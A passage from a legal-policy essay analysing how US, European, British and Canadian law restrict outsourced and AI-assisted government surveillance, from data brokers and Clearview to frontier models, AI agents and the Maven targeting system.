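Regulators and courts can also restrict the vendor directly, which avoids the question of whether it acts for the state. The FTC's order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel bars them from selling or using sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics and places of worship, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. Venntel's federal customers bought the data for those purposes.

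The order also requires the companies to check that their suppliers obtained people's consent. This may do more to limit government purchases, because it affects what data the companies have available to sell to anyone. If the check works, CBP can't buy records that Venntel was never entitled to collect. But the order binds only these two companies, and an agency can switch to a competitor.

The ACLU's 2022 settlement with Clearview in Illinois has a similar gap. Clearview agreed never to give most private companies in the United States access to its database of faces. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years. But federal agencies and police in other states could remain customers. By closing most of the private market, the settlement gave Clearview more reason to concentrate on government. CBP was still interested in February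 2026, when it drew up a *Clearview AI Statement of Work* (2026).

### One purchase under four rules

Suppose ICE pays a company for alerts about threats to a detention centre. The contract doesn't mention AI. When people protest outside, the company runs face recognition on footage from its own street cameras, using lawfully licensed photographs. It sends ICE the protesters' names and the times they were there.

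| Rule and key wording | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act: a system of records run "by or on behalf of the agency" | ICE's own file of alerts, if staff look people up by name | The company's database of faces and past protests |
| Executive Order 12333: "request any person to undertake" forbidden activities | Nothing here, because ICE is not an intelligence agency | The whole purchase |
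| M-25-21: AI used "by or on behalf of" an agency | Probably the face recognition, with testing and an impact assessment if ICE acts on the alerts | AI that ICE doesn't know the company is using |
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, if enacted: "in exchange for anything of value" | The payment | Probably the alerts, because they come from street cameras |

M-25-21 comes closest to covering the company's work, but it would require ICE to manage the risks, not to stop buying. If the company had instead identified the protesters from their phones' locations, the purchase ban would probably be the strongest of the four rules, because it would forbid the sale.

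A rule could cover both versions by restricting the result, however the vendor produced it. San Francisco's ordinance comes close to this for face recognition because it restricts information obtained from the technology as well as its use. A wider rule against acquiring any information about who attended a protest would leave fewer gaps, but it could also stop officers from reading a newspaper report that names the speakers. Legislators would have to decide which ordinary sources to exempt, and vendors would have a reason to make their products resemble those sources.

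## How European, British and Canadian law treat outsourced surveillance

In the United States, someone who objects to a vendor's surveillance often has to prove that the vendor acted for the government. European human rights law focuses more directly on the government's own responsibility. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges its 46 member states to secure people's rights, and a state that hands part of that job to a company usually remains responsible for the result. Other laws in Europe, Britain and Canada deal with outsourcing by regulating the police's suppliers, the data or the analysis, and some leave gaps much like the American ones.

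### Duties a state can't delegate

The European Court of Human Rights' *Costello-Roberts v. the United Kingdom* (1993) concerned corporal punishment at a private boarding school. In 1985 the headmaster hit a seven-year-old boy three times with a gym shoe. No pupil's fees came from public funds, and the British government argued that it had no part in the school's discipline.

The Court held that the government could still be responsible, because a state can't escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies. The state has to secure children's right to education, discipline is part of education, and children have the same right in private schools as in state ones. Jeremy still lost, because the Court did not think the punishment was severe enough to violate the Convention.

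This principle goes further than the American case about the prison doctor, since Britain had not hired or paid the school. But it depends on the state having an obligation, such as the duty to secure education, and no state has a duty to watch protesters.

The European Court of Human Rights applied the principle to surveillance in *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016). Savjeta Vukota-Bojić was hit by a motorcycle in 1995. She had compulsory accident insurance, which Swiss law lets private companies provide. Doctors disagreed for years about whether she could work, and she eventually refused another examination. In October 2006 her insurer had private detectives follow and film her on four days over about three weeks, for several hours each time. A neurologist chosen by the insurer studied the footage and earlier medical reports, without examining her, and put her incapacity for work at 10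 per cent. The insurer set her pension accordingly.

The Court attributed the insurer's conduct to Switzerland because the company was running the state's insurance scheme and Swiss courts already regarded such insurers as public authorities. It found that the filming interfered with her private life, even though the detectives watched her only in public, because they had followed her systematically and the insurer had kept the footage and used it against her.

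Switzerland lost because its law was too vague. The statutes let insurers take "the necessary investigative measures" but did not mention filming. They set no procedure for authorising or supervising surveillance, no maximum duration, and no rules on who could see the footage or when to destroy it. The Court accepted that this surveillance was less intrusive than tapping a phone, but held that the law still had to protect against abuse. It did not find that using the footage had made her court case unfair, so, like many American defendants, she won on privacy without getting the evidence excluded.

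The same kind of detective work can have a different legal result when the insurer acts for itself. Another man complained that an insurer had watched him from a public place to see how well he could move. The Court rejected his complaint as clearly unfounded, partly because the insurer was only protecting its own money, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR declares inadmissible application of man surveilled by insurance company*. States must also protect people from private intrusions, but they have more freedom in how they do so.

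After the 2016 judgment, the large accident insurer SUVA said it would stop using detectives "for the moment", Swissinfo's *European court slams 'vague' Swiss snooping laws* reported. The pause was temporary. Parliament wrote a more detailed law, which voters approved in a 2018 referendum. The law allows filming on up to 20 days within six months and requires a court's permission for tracking devices. Under the Convention, Switzerland had to limit outsourced surveillance but could continue it.

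A police force that hired a company to identify protesters would therefore find it hard to deny responsibility for the company's work in the European Court. It would also have trouble justifying that work, because in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) the Court found a violation after police used face recognition to identify and locate a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the Moscow metro. The protesters' claim would be harder to make if the company had collected the names for its own purposes before the police knew about them. Even then, once the police accepted the list, they would be collecting and using personal data themselves and would need a sufficiently clear law that allowed it.

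### British care homes and the public function test

The European Court decides whether a state is responsible, but domestic law determines whether a victim can sue the contractor, and Britain has struggled with that question. The Human Rights Act 1998 binds public authorities. These include private bodies with "functions of a public nature", except when the particular act is private. Parliament deliberately left the courts to decide which functions are public.

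*YL v Birmingham City Council and others* (2007), a House of Lords case, concerned an 84-year-old woman whom the council had placed in a care home run by Southern Cross, a private company. In June 2006 the company gave her 28 days' notice to leave. She argued that this violated her right to respect for her home. The judges held, by three votes to two, that the company was not performing a public function.

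Lord Scott, in the majority, stressed that Southern Cross ran a business for profit, could turn residents away and had no special statutory powers over them. The council's payments were fees for a service, not a subsidy. He also worried that if every contractor doing a council's work became a public authority, a firm supplying lifeguards to the municipal swimming pool might become one too, and perhaps so might the lifeguards.

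Lord Bingham thought the opposite answer was clearly right. In his view, Parliament knew that private firms had taken over many public services, and a company doing a public body's work by arrangement was "precisely the case" that the wording was meant to cover. He gave weight to the state's role, its detailed regulation of care homes, its willingness to pay and the residents' vulnerability. His approach seems closer to the Act's purpose, but Lord Scott's lifeguard example is a fair objection to any test that looks only at who did the job before.

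Parliament reversed the practical result, but only for social care. A 2008 statute applied the Human Rights Act to homes providing council-arranged care, and in 2015 the *Care Act 2014* replaced that provision with a broadly similar one. The current rule applies only if a public authority arranges or pays for the care under particular legal powers.

The human rights charity BIHR's *The Human Rights Act & Outsourcing Public Services* describes a man called Paul who fell outside that list. Public bodies paid for his place in a private care home after he left a psychiatric hospital. The home kept its doors locked, and he died there of causes related to the side effects of his medication. In *Sammut v Next Steps Mental Health Care* (2024), a court held that the home was not performing a public function, largely because it had no statutory power to detain him. If the same care had come under the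 Care Act, his family could have brought a human rights claim against the home.

Parliament then filled that gap too, with section 51 of the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), in force since 6 April 2026. Under that section, registered providers perform a public function when they supply this kind of after-care or when they treat psychiatric inpatients at the health service's expense.

Parliament has made no similar rule for surveillance contractors. A company that searches footage for the police would probably argue, as Southern Cross did, that it works for profit, has no police powers and can refuse customers. A claimant could answer that investigating crime is a much more traditional state function than running a care home. The outcome is uncertain, but a claimant who can't sue the company can still sue the police. In *Ali v Serco*, a Scottish court held that the company that changed the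 locks on an asylum seeker's home was not performing a public function, while the Home Office kept its own duties towards her. Being able to sue the police leaves the claimant better off than an American who has to show that a purchase was a search before the Constitution limits it.

### AI used on behalf of the police

The EU's AI Act avoids some of this argument by defining the activity instead of the company. *Article 3* defines law enforcement as work carried out by law enforcement authorities "or on their behalf". A private body that the law entrusts with police powers counts as a law enforcement authority.

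These definitions matter most for the ban on real-time face recognition and similar identification in public places for law enforcement. The ban has exceptions for finding particular victims, preventing specific threats such as terrorist attacks, and searching for suspects in listed crimes. None of them would cover identifying everyone at a lawful march. A police force could not avoid the ban by hiring a company to identify people, and the company could not avoid it by waiting a few minutes before sending the names, because "real-time" includes short delays.

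The law is less clear about when a company without a contract is acting on the police's behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main official guidance, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 28*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines' examples are transport companies, sports federations and banks that the police have entrusted with specific actions against crime. An arrangement like Project NOLA's in New Orleans might count as acting on the police's behalf, because officers received its alerts on an app for two years. A shop that scanned faces for its own security and sent the police one unsolicited tip probably would not.

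Some of the Act's other bans depend less on this relationship. One covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. Freshfields notes that this ban can apply to companies that offer crime analytics to the police, if the law has entrusted them with public powers, and to banks that predict criminal risk to meet a legal duty. It does not generally apply to a business that assesses risks for its own ordinary purposes.

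The ban on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage applies to anyone, so it is a better obstacle to a product like Clearview than a rule about police use alone. But its wording covers AI that creates or expands such a database, and does not clearly forbid searching an existing one.

Most of the Act's detailed rules for police AI are not yet in force. The Act does not ban face recognition done after the fact, but classes it as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The high-risk category also covers many other tools used by or on behalf of the police. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026.

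| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definitions, the Act's scope and the bans described above |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including many police uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in use before December 2027 is generally exempt from the high-risk duties until someone significantly changes its design, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force that buys a face search tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the duties apply.

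### Exemptions that pass to the contractor

One of the AI Act's exemptions also covers contractors. Under Article 2(3), as reproduced by the legal database ETO Agora, the Act does not apply to AI sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever organisation does the work. If an intelligence service hires a company to run face recognition on a march for national security purposes, the company can also rely on the exemption.

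The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a vendor sells the same tool to an intelligence service and a city police force, the sale to the intelligence service doesn't exempt the police force's use. But a government may describe a protest as a security matter, and the people being watched may have no way to check whether it is one. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights would still apply, though neither contains the AI Act's specific bans.

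EU law can restrict outsourced surveillance where it might not restrict direct surveillance. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice considered British rules that made phone and internet companies pass bulk data to the intelligence agencies. The government argued that national security lay outside EU law. The Court held that EU privacy law still governed the companies' handling of the data, although it might not have applied if the agencies had collected the data directly without imposing duties on the companies. The AI Act prevents a similar result by exempting national security activity whoever performs it.

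The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) follows a similar pattern to its human rights convention. Article 3 covers AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". For other private activity, countries must address the risks but can choose how. They need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, provided those activities respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence.

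The Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from the Council's member states. Many governments signed it after it opened in September 2024, including the United States and Britain, but none had ratified it by mid-2025. A signature alone doesn't bind a country to carry out the treaty, so at that point it gave people no protection against a vendor.

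### Searching a database that someone else keeps

Britain has taken a stricter approach to one part of the national security problem. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already required the intelligence services, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, to get a warrant before they kept and examined a bulk personal dataset, a collection of records mostly about people of no intelligence interest. But those rules didn't apply when a service looked through a similar dataset on another organisation's system without keeping a copy.

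Part 7B of the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which Parliament added in 2024, also requires a warrant for intelligence agencies to examine bulk personal datasets held by a vendor. A government minister must decide that the examination is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the decision except in urgent cases. The US intelligence agencies' policy on commercial data also covers access to records held by a vendor, but under that policy the agency approves its own purchase.

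Part 7B could cover searches of phone locations that a broker keeps and sells access to, but only where the intelligence service has a type or extent of access that isn't generally available, commercially or otherwise. The service may therefore need no warrant under Part 7B to search a dataset that any customer can search on the same terms. The rule is best suited to special arrangements, such as a company opening its internal records to MI5 or a product sold only to governments. It doesn't apply to the police.

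The Act could also leave a gap when the vendor does the analysis. It was written for a service that examines someone else's data, as when an MI5 officer searches a company's records. If the company instead runs its own analysis and sends MI5 only the conclusion, MI5 could argue that it never had access to the dataset. A court might reject that argument if MI5 had designed the search.

### Clearview and unlawfully collected data

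Canada's privacy commissioner asked whether the police may use a vendor that collected its data illegally. In February 2021 the federal commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that Clearview had broken Canadian privacy law by gathering people's photographs without consent. Its database then held more than three billion images.

In June 2021 the federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, had also broken the law by using it. The federal Privacy Act lets a government institution collect personal information only if the information relates directly to its programmes or activities. Therrien reasoned that information a third party had collected unlawfully could not meet this test. The RCMP therefore had to check that its supplier's practices were lawful before using the product.

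The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act did not expressly require such checks and that they would place an unreasonable burden on the police. The objection has some merit, because an officer who receives information from a company often can't investigate how the company got it. It is much weaker when the police subscribe to a database of billions of faces, because the main legal risk was obvious and the RCMP had time to ask about it.

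The force first told the commissioner's office that it did not use Clearview. It later said it had used the product mainly to identify victims of online child abuse. But according to its own records, only about 6 per cent of its searches appeared to be for that purpose, and it could not account for about 85 per cent.

The RCMP rejected the legal finding but agreed to improve its checks on new technology. By then Clearview had left the Canadian market. The commissioner could only make recommendations under the Privacy Act, and asked Parliament to make the duty explicit. The finding is therefore persuasive but doesn't settle the law. If courts adopted it, an agency could lose access to a product because of what the vendor did before any contract existed, and nobody would have to show that the vendor had acted for the police.

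The British dispute was about whether Clearview fell outside data protection law because its customers were foreign government bodies. In 2022 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the company more than £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview had no British customers by then, and it said its clients were foreign police and national security bodies. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine, reasoning that the data protection rules did not cover the work of foreign governments.

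The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview was still a private company even though it sold to foreign states, so regulating it did not amount to regulating its government clients. An overseas company can fall under the rules by monitoring people's behaviour, and the tribunal interpreted monitoring broadly. It could include automatically collecting data for later use, even if nobody at the company was watching a particular person. The tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider Clearview's other objections, so the ruling did not itself restore the fine.

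The Canadian finding would make the police answerable for Clearview's illegal collection, while the British ruling stops Clearview from avoiding responsibility on the ground that its customers are police. Neither decision depends on whether Clearview was performing a public function.

### Analysing data is a separate intrusion

Even lawfully held data can reveal too much when software combines it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this in a February 2023 case about police laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. Hesse's police had been using software from the American company Palantir to connect their databases and search for links between people, places and events. Hamburg had passed a similar law but was not yet using it.

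The court held that automated analysis interferes with people's right to control how their personal data is used, separately from the original collection. Software can produce knowledge about someone that no single record contained. It may also draw attention to people who did nothing to invite suspicion, such as witnesses, because their names are in the same files.

The reason the police need depends on how much data they analyse, what kind it is, and what the software can do with it. A simple search for a suspect's earlier addresses needs less justification than an open-ended search for patterns. For the most intrusive analysis, the police need a sufficiently specific danger to an especially important interest, such as someone's life. The court was particularly cautious about self-learning systems, because their reasoning may be hard to check. It also warned that software from private companies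 or foreign states could allow hidden manipulation or access by outsiders.

Both laws were unconstitutional because they allowed far-reaching analysis without strict enough conditions. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse did so and kept the software.

A US agency can argue that because it bought records lawfully, it may analyse them as it likes, and American courts have not settled the question. Under the German approach, the agency would need separate legal authority for the analysis, even for records it lawfully held. A police department that bought phone location records could not rely on the purchase alone to work out who attended a protest and where they went afterwards.

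Hiring a company to do the analysis shouldn't change that. European data protection law generally treats a firm that handles data on an agency's instructions as the agency's processor and keeps the agency responsible for the work. The ruling applies less clearly to a vendor that analyses its own data and offers the finished result to many customers, because the police may not have directed the analysis. They would still need legal authority to obtain and use the result, but a court would have to decide how much of the vendor's earlier intrusion to count against the police.

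## Applying the law to frontier AI sold as a service

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them and sell access to government agencies. An agency can use a single model to review police reports, search a file of phone locations and draft a briefing on a protest's organisers. The law that applies therefore depends less on the product than on whose data the model processes, who requested the output and who acts on it.

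The United States has no equivalent of the German ruling that automated analysis is an intrusion in its own right. Most American restrictions apply when an agency acquires information. Few limit what the agency may infer from information it already has, and frontier models make such inference much easier.

### A model on the agency's own records

Suppose a city's police load their incident reports, plate-reader records and body-camera transcripts into a vendor's model and ask who went to a march. The department is conducting the search, and its officers decide what to do with the answer. It is settled that the Constitution and the city's ordinances bind an officer who uses software just as they bind one who reads the files by hand. Running the model on the vendor's servers shouldn't change that, because the vendor would handle the records on the department's instructions.

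Those rules place few limits on the analysis itself, however. Courts generally don't consider it a new search when the police look again at records they lawfully hold. In *Johnson v. Quander* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that the government does not conduct a search each time it checks a lawfully obtained DNA profile against its database.

The main contrary authority is *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), which concerns the section 702 foreign intelligence programme. The Second Circuit held that when agents query the programme's stored messages for information about someone in the United States, the query itself must be reasonable, even if the original collection was lawful. A model that reads everything a police department holds raises a similar concern, but a court would have to extend the ruling to cover ordinary police files.

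Congress has occasionally regulated data analysis directly. Under the Privacy Act's computer-matching rules, a federal agency that compares databases to check benefit claims needs a written agreement and generally has to verify a match before it cuts anyone's payments. Those rules would cover some fraud detection by AI, but not a search for protesters.

A general-purpose model can also weaken a ban on a particular tool. The city forbids face recognition, but the model might identify marchers from number plates, witness statements or the way they write online. None of these methods uses face recognition, so the department could get much the same list without breaking the ban.

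### A model on purchased data

If the department buys phone location data to run the model on, the purchase is probably a search after *Chatrie*, though this is an inference because *Chatrie* concerned records obtained by compulsion, not purchase. The case against buying social media posts that anyone can read is much weaker. Once the department lawfully holds the data, it is in much the same legal position as when it runs the model on its own files.

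The model can add considerable capability. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that older police and intelligence software mostly linked records through a shared identifier, such as a phone number. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can sometimes connect records that share no identifier by comparing what people wrote and how they wrote it. In recent studies, such models matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

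An analyst can also start with a trait instead of a suspect, and ask who in the data is likely to join a protest against ICE. Just Security points out that the analyst may act on the answer even though it could be wrong, because ignoring a correct warning can bring more blame than following a false one.

Rules that classify data by its contents, such as the intelligence agencies' policy on commercially available information, can miss sensitive information that a model could infer from the data. A file of posts about football and traffic may contain no political opinions, yet a model could infer the politics of the people who wrote them. An agency that read the policy narrowly could treat the purchase as routine, then use a model to infer the sensitive information. According to Just Security, the policy doesn't address the possibility that language models will make its safeguards less effective.

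The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban adds little if the agencies are right that their purchases are lawful, because the memorandum relies on other rules to define what is lawful. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. The memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which was to match the rules for other federal AI "to the extent appropriate".

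### A vendor that sends only the answer

A vendor can run the model on data it holds and give the agency only names, scores or alerts, without the phone records or camera footage behind them. A court could treat this output as the result of a private search, a business record the agency bought, or the product of the agency's own search.

The private search rule fits best if the vendor compiled a list of marchers before any officer showed interest. Even then, nobody at the company may have looked at the list, and appeals courts disagree about whether the rule covers files that no employee opened, even when software matched them exactly to known images. A model's estimate that someone attended a march is much less certain than those matches. If the model produces the name only when an officer types a question, there was no earlier private search for the police to repeat.

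The argument that the answer is a purchased record has a different weakness, because the third-party doctrine covers only what people have handed over. A marcher may have given an app their location, but they never told anyone that they were an organiser; the model inferred that. The department could reply that the vendor owns its conclusions, as a credit bureau owns its scores, and that nobody expects a score to be private from paying customers.

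Tanner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, proposes treating the government's acquisition of model outputs as a search even when it gets them through private firms. A name that a vendor derived from protected location records would then be protected too. But the rule might be too broad, because buying a score based entirely on public facts would also count as a search. A narrower rule could depend on whether the police would have needed a warrant for the data the model used. A court could derive that rule from *Chatrie* without deciding that every inference deserves protection.

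The department has the weakest defence when an officer writes the prompt, because the officer has chosen the target, the place and the purpose, and the vendor's computers only carry out the instruction. A court could reach the same result through the government agent test, because the company searched at the officer's request. This reasoning is an inference from cases about people and parcels. An alert sent under a standing subscription is harder to classify, since the police asked for a type of result but not for a particular person.

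San Francisco's face recognition ban and the federal rules on AI used "on behalf of" agencies would probably still apply. Montana's ban on buying precise location data is less certain to apply, because a vendor might argue that it sold only the conclusion that someone was at the march. A judge might well reject that argument, because the conclusion is a statement about where the person was.

### AI agents that act on the result

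An AI agent carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, using tools such as databases and email. Suppose the department tells a vendor's agents to prevent disorder at marches, and the agents buy phone records, identify the organisers, add them to a police watchlist and send patrols to their homes.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court would have to attribute its conduct to the vendor, the department or both. The Constitution clearly applies when the patrol stops somebody, but it is less certain whether it also binds the vendor. A vendor whose software can place people on a police list and direct officers is using powers that an ordinary company doesn't have, which seems a stronger basis for treating it as a state actor than a contract to supply reports.

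The Michigan benefits case only partly supports this, because the firms in that case had employees working beside state staff. An AI company might have no employees in the police department, though claimants could respond that its AI agents had direct access to police systems.

A federal agency couldn't openly let a vendor's AI agents run a criminal investigation, because running one is an inherently governmental function. It could instead have an official approve each step, and it might cite *Consumers' Research* to argue that a power to veto is enough, but the federal purchasing rules separately require officials to keep effective control.

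Rules that depend on a request are especially hard to apply to agents. San Francisco, for example, makes an exception for face recognition results that a department didn't ask for. If an agent used face recognition without being told to, the officer could truthfully deny having requested it. A court should probably treat an instruction to identify the organisers as a request for whatever tools the agent had permission to use. Otherwise, a department could reduce its legal risk by making its instructions vaguer.

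### The march under each arrangement

| Arrangement | What happens | Who searches and who decides | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model on police records | Officers ask for a list of attendees drawn from reports and plate readers | The department does both | City rules and the Constitution bind the department; rereading lawful records is generally not a new search | A court might require the query itself to be reasonable |
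| Vendor's model on purchased data | The model links phones in the square to homes and online accounts | The department does both | The police generally need a warrant to compel phone-location records | Buying those records is probably a search; analysing public posts probably isn't |
| Vendor's model on the vendor's data | The company sends names, with a score for each | The vendor searches; officers decide whom to pursue | The Fourth Amendment doesn't limit a company acting on its own initiative | An officer's prompt probably makes it the department's search |
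| Vendor's AI agents | Agents put organisers on a watchlist and send patrols | The agents do both, unless an officer must approve | The Constitution applies to any stop by officers | The vendor is probably a state actor when its agents use police powers |

### Whether combining records can be a search

The best hope for a constitutional limit on analysis comes from *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by a suspected drug dealer and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the physical attachment of the device. Five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought that long-term tracking could violate a person's reasonable expectation of privacy even if the police never touched the car.

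People on the street could see any one of Jones's trips. The concurring justices were concerned with what the full record of his trips showed, which nobody would have learned by following the car for an afternoon. Justice Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to collect records of their movements that reveal their political and religious beliefs.

Kerr explains in the abstract of *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012) that courts had previously judged each step of an investigation individually. Under the mosaic theory, steps that are not searches on their own can together amount to a search. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of later decisions, suggests that many lower courts since *Carpenter* have considered how revealing the data is in aggregate.

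Applying this to a model requires another step, because the police in *Jones* and *Carpenter* gathered a long record of one kind about one person. A model can combine many short records of different kinds, each of which the police obtained lawfully for some other reason. *Carpenter* offers a little support for treating that combination as a search, because the Court rejected the argument that cell-site records were harmless until the police drew inferences from them. But the Court used those inferences to explain why acquiring the records was a search, and didn't hold that drawing them was a separate search.

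Judges have begun to raise the possibility that AI could make otherwise lawful surveillance too intrusive, but they have not decided the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for Congress written before the *Chatrie* decision, found that federal courts had generally rejected challenges to license plate readers. One district judge nonetheless wondered whether, and when, linking the images to a larger network or enhancing them with AI could make the surveillance too intrusive. An appeals court that allowed a pole camera likewise warned that combining one with face recognition or AI could reveal much more about someone's life, though neither remark binds other courts.

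A common objection to the mosaic theory is that an officer who has made three lawful queries can't tell whether a fourth will turn them all into a search. This is less of a problem with an AI model, because an officer can use one prompt to have it examine everything at once, which gives a court a single, recorded act to judge. The court could require a warrant for certain prompts without having to count days of surveillance.

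It is harder to explain why combining facts should count as a search. Detectives have always compared statements, receipts and maps, and a rule against that would make investigation impossible. Defenders of the theory can reply that software does this on a scale no detective could, but they then have to say at what scale it becomes a search. Courts would also have to decide which records count towards that threshold, and what evidence to exclude if each record was lawfully obtained.

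The theory also applies poorly to the march, because it protects a person from a detailed record built up over weeks, and the police want one fact about each of several thousand people. *Chatrie* may help the marchers more, since it protects even short location records, but it wouldn't cover the use of a model to identify the same people from their posts and number plates.

### When analysis becomes cheap

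In *Jones*, Justice Alito observed that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical ones. Following a car for four weeks took a team of officers, so the police did it only in important cases, without needing a law to limit them. The rule that anyone may read a number plate in public developed when a person had to be there to read it.

Monitoring people used to take more labour. During the Vietnam War, the US Army's domestic intelligence programme used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security, or roughly 67 files per agent. The recent $125 million ICE contract is for services that could monitor a million people, which comes to $125 a person if the agency uses the full capacity. That is probably less than a day's pay for the officer who would once have followed that person. At the local level, a search of Fog's phone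 location data costs a few dollars.

Agencies that bought more data also used to need more staff to analyse it. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Ordinary software can filter such a database, and a language model can then read and summarise what is left. Local police are getting simpler tools of this kind. The Congressional Research Service reports that one licence-plate-reader company lets officers search its images with a phrase such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back".

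A restriction whose wording hasn't changed can therefore permit far more surveillance than it used to. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, told Axios that the department already had sufficient policy on AI and autonomous weapons. He may be right about weapons, but the department's rules on purchased data leave much to its own judgement.

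Automated analysis could also make some investigations less intrusive. A model could filter out people who merely walked past the march, so that an officer never saw their names. An auditor who read a log of the prompts could see exactly what the officer asked. But no general rule requires police to use models this way.

Fast analysis also weakens human review. Many AI rules depend on an official having time to check the output. If a model produces a thousand names in an hour, the official can approve them all without checking them and still satisfy a rule that requires only approval.

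### Human judgement and the Maven system

The US military's rule on autonomous weapons has the same weakness. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

The directive's strictest review applies to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve most of these systems before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent military need, and Congress has since added a provision on notification of waivers, summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

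Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. They may find, track and rank potential targets, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapon systems.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps military staff plan strikes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff clicking, dragging and dropping to do in minutes what used to take hours or days. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude is one part of the system. Staff run the software on the military's own intelligence, much as the city police might run a model on their own files.

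If Maven isn't a weapon system, the directive doesn't cover it. If it is part of one, it is probably semi-autonomous as long as an officer selects each target. The testing rules would then apply, but not the senior review, which is the strictest control. This is an inference from the 2023 text.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. It proposes extending the definition to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Even the broader definition wouldn't cover Maven as long as an officer has to approve each strike.

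NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop", and reports the official's view that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. The official is right about responsibility, because the law of armed conflict requires commanders to limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, as the broadcaster KTVZ notes. But the official overstated the human's role under the directive, which lets the department field weapons that choose their own targets if they pass review.

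The 2026 war in Iran tested how much judgement this leaves. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior US officials have said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that Maven helped pick and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but this doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people work at once and planners may have prepared some targets earlier.

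On the first day, 28 February, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives a death toll of at least 157, including 120 schoolchildren. Other reports put it at about 175. The New York Times reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, but by September the military had not officially acknowledged this. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

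AI's part in the school strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's sources blamed people working with outdated information. Both accounts could be true, because software will recommend a school if the military's database still lists the building as a base. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision.

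*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, claims more than its evidence supports. The Bloomberg investigation it relays described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

The strike alone doesn't prove that AI displaced human judgement, since US forces have made deadly mistakes without it. Crootof (2026) cites the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Defenders of the system, such as Global Security Review, say that analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. Some experts told Tech Brew that this oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. To determine whether AI displaced the officers' judgement, investigators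 would need to know how long they had to decide, what they saw on the screen and whether they could tell how old the images were.

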